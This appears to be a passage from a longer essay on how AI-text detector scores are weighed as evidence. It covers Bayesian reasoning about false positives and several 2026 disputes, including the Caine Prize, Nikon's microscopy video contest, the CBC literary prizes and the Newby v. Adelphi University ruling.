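In an earlier example, a flag raised the probability that a work was machine-made from 5% to 83%. That would satisfy a preponderance standard, but a university that punished 100 students on flags of this strength should expect about 17 of them to be honest. To reach 99% certainty, it would need further evidence about 21 times as likely to turn up against a cheat as against an honest student. A sensible institution would require more certainty for harsher penalties, so a teacher could ask a student how she wrote an essay on much weaker evidence than the university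 would need to expel her.

Organisations differ on who bears the burden of proof. FIDE, the chess federation, places it on the player once a statistical score passes its threshold. The literature professor David Gaertner points out in *Defending the Human* (Trace & Address, 2026) that CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, can disqualify entrants to its literary prizes who fail to provide "adequate proof" of eligibility. Bloggers and magazines that publish a detector's score don't have to meet any set standard, although the publicity may do more harm than an official penalty.

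The table compares four disputes that courts, organisers or the public argued over in 2026:

| | What raised suspicion | What the accused could answer | What decided the matter | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caine Prize | A Pangram score in The Atlantic | Dated drafts, the publisher's records | A review of drafts, metadata and interviews | New declarations and an AI policy |
| Nikon video contest | Specialists saw implausible cells | AI only enhanced real footage | Nikon's investigation | Nikon promised to revisit its rules |
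| CBC literary prizes | Pangram and Originality.ai scores | Denials, an account of how the poem began | Nothing by 7 December | Nothing by 7 December |
| Newby v. Adelphi | A Turnitin score | A denial, two other detectors' results | Faults in the university's procedure | The university had to clear his record |

### The Caine Prize

In October 2026 the Caine Prize, which awards £10,000 for a short story by an African writer, went to "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Kundizeza. Days later the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the narrator had the personality of a chatbot and that the AI detector Pangram flagged almost the entire story. According to Mutsaka, the only part it did not flag was an extract from another author's poem.

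The magazine defended the article in an email quoted in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winning stories as fully human and that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right. Earlier winners are a better comparison for a Caine story than a general collection of web pages, so this check is relevant to step 3 of the accuser's argument. However, a detector with a false positive rate as high as 11% could still make no errors on 25 stories. Most of those stories also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how unaided writers sound now.

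Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn the characters and setting from his own life. He answered the suggestion that the story was unlike his earlier work by arguing that a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five or more years. His argument is reasonable because comparisons with past work are strongest when the samples are recent, as they were for the Trackmania driver whose livestreams investigators compared with his disputed runs.

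The prize had little time to investigate before the accusation became public. Its chair, Ellah Wakatama, says in the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) that the magazine contacted her on a Friday and published on the Sunday. She wished the magazine had looked for human evidence as well as the score. Vara told the BBC that Pangram's internal research showed its assessments were rarely wrong.

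The prize opened its review the day the article appeared and finished it a month later. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, which consisted of four Word documents before the final submission and represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He worked on the story from April to June 2025 and communicated at length with the poet who had inspired it. The board found no evidence that he had used generative AI and confirmed the award.

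Records the magazine already held would be harder to fake than Kundizeza's own files. The board's statement doesn't include the drafts or the investigator's report, so outsiders can't see how the prose changed between drafts. A first draft with clumsy sentences that the author later fixed would be more persuasive than one that already contained the finished paragraphs.

People who still doubt the decision give more weight to Pangram's low error rate. Kundizeza told NPR that some were "doubling down" on the score and treated anyone who questioned it as hostile to technology. How much the review should change a doubter's mind depends on the error rate he assumes. If he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a prizewinner used AI, and believes that the detector catches 90% of AI-written stories and wrongly flags one human story in 1,000, then a flag raises the odds of AI use to 100 to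 1. To bring the odds back to even, draft records would have to be 100 times as likely to come from an honest writer as from a dishonest one.

If he assumes that the detector wrongly flags 2% of stories like the disputed one, the odds after the flag are only 5 to 1. Records five times as likely to come from an honest writer as from a dishonest one would then be enough. A 2% rate is consistent with the check of 150 old Pan-African Review articles described earlier. Nobody has measured the rate for African short fiction, or how often a dishonest writer could satisfy a forensic investigator. Only the reviewers have examined Kundizeza's files, and they found nothing to support the accusation.

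The prize then changed its rules for 2027, requiring AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from shortlisted writers. It also promised guidance for judges and a published process for handling future concerns. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that the new policy excludes AI-generated text even if a person has edited or rewritten it, bars AI-translated stories and allows grammar and spelling tools. Anyone running a detector for the prize will need the writer's consent. This prevents judges from secretly scanning a shortlist, but a magazine's readers can still run detectors on the stories once they are public.

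### Other prizes where records or admissions mattered

The Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", and readers accused him of using AI. Somebody ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, which flagged at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers (Kejera, 2026, *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*). The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed the allegations and found them unfounded, according to NPR. But the magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners every year since 2012, stopped doing so after the accusation.

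In May 2026 Pangram flagged 88% of "Descend", a story by the Montreal writer Chanel Sutherland that had won the Commonwealth prize almost a year earlier. She said she had written it herself, and her publisher supported her.

In France, the Académie Goncourt dropped the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien's first novel from its longlist in September. He denied using AI. CityNews Vancouver's *CBC literary prize dispute sparks another debate over AI allegations* (2026) reports that the Académie acted over both allegations of AI use and separate plagiarism claims about his earlier work. It is therefore hard to tell how much the AI evidence mattered. His Quebec publisher cut ties with him in October, alleging that document metadata pointed to AI use.

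File metadata therefore helped Kundizeza and counted against Orélien. It is more useful as evidence because it can do both. But the publisher's allegation is hard to assess without knowing what the metadata contained. A short editing time, for example, may mean that the author pasted in AI-generated text, or that he wrote the chapter in another program and copied it across.

A day after winning the same prize in November, Philippe Jaenada admitted using AI, according to a headline carried by Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026), which adds that questions of double standards followed. An admission removes the need for a detector, but it does not settle which uses the rules forbid or whether organisers apply them equally.

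### Nikon's video contest

Ning Xu of Tsinghua University in Beijing was the first winner of the 2026 Small World in Motion, Nikon's annual contest for films shot through a microscope. His video appeared to show cilia, the tiny hairs that sweep mucus out of the airways, beating in a child with a rare respiratory disease.

Researchers raised suspicions in the Nikon contest without needing a text or image detector. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) reports that they objected to the size and structure of the cells. An associate professor at the University of Florida said that some structures "pop in and out of existence". Such signs take expertise to spot, and they are strong because a cilium can't vanish and reappear in living tissue. A film can still appear to show this if the microscope loses focus or software processes the frames badly, so the specialists'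 case depended on ruling out such faults.

Ian Donovan, a PhD student at UT Southwestern Medical Center, then said the source image seemed to carry a watermark indicating that AI had generated it. Two former judges of the contest also expressed doubts.

Xu admitted to using AI but said he had used it only in processing, to make features visible in greyscale microscope images. He denied that AI had generated the video, the cilia or their movement, and insisted that he had followed the rules, which allow researchers to make structures easier to see. They usually do so by staining the sample.

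The watermark alone could not show whether his account or his critics' was correct, because an image model may put the same mark on a real picture it has only sharpened or coloured as on one it has invented. The vanishing structures fit his account less well, since enhancing a recording should not make cilia appear where there were none. However, an AI enhancer fills in detail that the microscope did not capture, and if the original is faint, it may invent much of what the viewer sees.

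The unprocessed recording could have shown how much the AI had added, and some scientists said Xu could have removed the doubts by sharing it. Nikon investigated, found that he had broken the rules and gave first place to Nguyen Nam Nhat of Vietnam for a film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism. The company said it would revisit its rules and evaluation procedures. Requiring the original recording from every finalist would be an obvious change, since scientists already have to keep raw data for other reasons and honest entrants would almost always be able to supply it.

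### The CBC literary prizes

Larah Luna won the CBC Short Story Prize in May 2026 with "A Season of Crows", and Adam Keith Johnston won the CBC Poetry Prize on 26 November with "The Hydrangea". Discordia Review, an independent newsletter, ran both works through Pangram after a reader's tip and reported that each scored 100% AI-generated. Gaertner notes that the newsletter called its evidence "circumstantial". On 1 December the detector company Originality.ai published scores of 97% for the story and 88% for the poem, and said the scores were not proof.

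The two detectors may share some mistakes, and the poem is difficult for any detector to judge. It has only 323 words, by Audet's count in *The Good, the Bad, the Ugly* (2026), and Pangram's makers report a much higher false positive rate for poetry than for most other writing. Pangram might treat a text that short as a single segment, in which case it could report only 0% or 100%.

Originality.ai's chief executive, Jon Gillham, said the company's detector classified only one of 35 CBC short stories, Luna's, as likely AI-generated. That suggests the detector doesn't flag literary fiction indiscriminately. But the same result would be expected if it wrongly flagged about 3% of human-written stories and Luna's happened to be the one error.

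Both winners told The Canadian Press in writing that the works were their own. Luna said her story grew out of grief for her mother. Johnston said he developed the poem from chapters of an autobiography he began a couple of years ago, about mourning his mother with his father. If he still has the chapters, they could help him far more than a denial, particularly if he emailed them to someone at the time. He has offered to cooperate with a review. Gaertner objects that answering the accusation means putting Johnston's private life on display, and compares the readers who run such tests to coroners. Gaertner says he doesn't know whether either writer used AI.

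CBC's finalists confirm in a signed waiver that they are the sole authors and used no AI tools to create the text. At least five established Canadian writers read each shortlisted work. CBC has cited both safeguards, but neither is strong evidence of authorship. A dishonest entrant would sign the waiver too, and most readers in the studies described earlier could not reliably recognise machine writing. Audet faults the poem's clichés and asks how it won, but a dull poem on a common subject is as likely to come from a beginner as from a machine.

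On 4 December a CBC spokesperson would not say whether the broadcaster was reviewing the entries, and Gaertner wrote on 7 December that CBC had announced no review. The rules allow CBC to demand "adequate proof" but don't specify what would prove human authorship, who may ask for proof or what should prompt a request. Until CBC answers those questions, neither winner can know what would clear them. Even an official decision may not fully undo the damage. Gaertner cites 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 readers rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine had written them.

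### Newby v. Adelphi University

Courts have rarely had to decide disputes over suspected AI use, and a New York ruling of 28 January 2026 shows that they may not need to say much about AI when they do. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin's detector scored it 100% AI-generated. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for using AI, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

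Newby denied that AI had written the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The professor also reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly. Grammarly can correct grammar or generate whole passages, so even on the professor's account, the admission could have meant either permitted help or a breach.

The judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, found that the university's decision was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She identified several faults:

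- The professor had emailed Newby that he expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and advised him to reply that AI had not written the essay. Marber held that this undermined the accusation.
- The university did not let Newby have an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct required.
- Michael Lacombe, the integrity officer who issued the decision, did not consider the two detector results in Newby's favour.
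- Lacombe also handled the appeal against his own decision, which made the right of appeal meaningless.

The first fault is the most debatable, because the professor's email expressed surprise at the procedure and did not plainly withdraw his accusation. The other faults would remain whatever the evidence was. The university's code required a finding based on a preponderance of the relevant information, and Lacombe could not have weighed that information properly if he ignored half of it. The parents' detector results might have been wrong or deserved little weight, but he had to consider them before deciding that.

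Marber was reviewing Adelphi's decision, not deciding for herself whether Newby had used AI. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, and intervene only if a decision is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, or if the university fails to follow its own rules. She annulled the decision and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She did not find that Newby had written the essay unaided, although some reports called the ruling an exoneration, and she did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy. Another university could still rely on a detector if it followed its own procedure and explained its reasons.

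Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity. Newby's case was an exception, but few students could afford a similar lawsuit. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. The penalty was only a workshop, but she feared a second accusation could lead to expulsion.

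A flag can also be hard to contest when nobody explains it. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reports that the violation report gave no details of how Turnitin reached its score. A student told only that his essay scored 100% has no specific claim to rebut, such as an accusation that he invented a source, which he could answer by producing the source.

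### Universities that use or avoid detectors

American universities are turning away from detectors, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026), although chatbots have made large-scale cheating easier than ever. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector as early as August 2023. It calculated that, at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin then claimed, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. It also objected that Turnitin had not explained in detail how the detector worked.

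The first objection has weakened as detectors have improved. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector would wrongly flag seven or eight of the same 75,000 papers. The second objection still applies to the best commercial detectors, which show users a label but not the reasons for it. Some educators also still doubt that the tools are reliable enough, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

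Universities that keep detectors can argue that dropping them would be worse. Without one, a teacher who suspects an essay has only his own judgement, and readers who don't use language models for writing were barely better than chance at recognising machine text. He may also be quicker to suspect a student whose English sounds foreign. Teachers could still paste essays into free detectors, which may be much less accurate and whose results nobody records.

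A university can also use a detector to find out how common AI use is without accusing anyone. The study of public policy applications described earlier found a rise in AI use that admissions staff would have struggled to measure by reading. The programme could have replaced its essays with interviews on the basis of that result, whatever it did about individual applicants.

Many of the arguments on both sides concern what happens after a detector flags a student's work. Adelphi's professor recommended a three-hour course, a mild response to a score of 100%, but the university turned his report into a finding of guilt before anyone heard Newby's appeal. Newby's lawyer, Mark Lesko, told Newsday that the ruling should lead colleges to overhaul their AI policies. A university could keep its detector and still meet Marber's procedural objections if it let the student bring an adviser, considered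 the student's evidence, and had someone other than the original decision-maker hear any appeal.

### When the score did not decide

Each of the literary disputes and the Adelphi case began with a detector's score, but those who later reviewed them decided on other grounds. The Caine reviewers relied on drafts and interviews, and Marber relied on the university's conduct. In the game disputes described earlier, admissions by Sandfall and some Trackmania drivers also did more to establish the facts than the signs that had raised suspicion.

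Nikon's case is a partial exception, because the physical impossibilities in the video remained important evidence after Xu had given his explanation. Specialists could point to them, and he could try to explain them. ICML's hidden phrases are a clearer exception, because the conference could calculate their error rate and rejected hundreds of papers based on them.

The cases that reach the news are also a biased sample, because they involve public prizes or people with the money and determination to fight. A student who agrees to attend a workshop after a detector flags her work leaves no court ruling, whether she cheated or just wanted the matter to end. In cases like hers, the detector's score alone may decide the outcome.

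Organisers have mostly responded by asking entrants to declare that they did not use AI. A declaration clarifies what the rule forbids, which helps with step 5, and gives organisers a simpler charge to bring against someone who lied. But there is little reason to think it stops many people. Pangram flagged nearly half of the public policy programme's 2025 applicants, who had to sign a similar statement.

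The Giller Prize and the Writers' Trust of Canada both bar AI-written books but largely rely on publishers to enforce this, Thompson (2026) reports in *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position*. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller Prize, argues that publishing houses work closely with their authors and are better placed to know whether they used AI. Editors do often see a book develop over months. That helps less with newcomers such as Luna and Johnston, who had no earlier publications and may have had no editor to vouch for them.

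Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award avoids most of these disputes by allowing AI. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries to its 13th contest, or 23%, as partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Under CBC's rules, which exclude text that comes even partly from AI, that writer would have had a reason not to disclose it.
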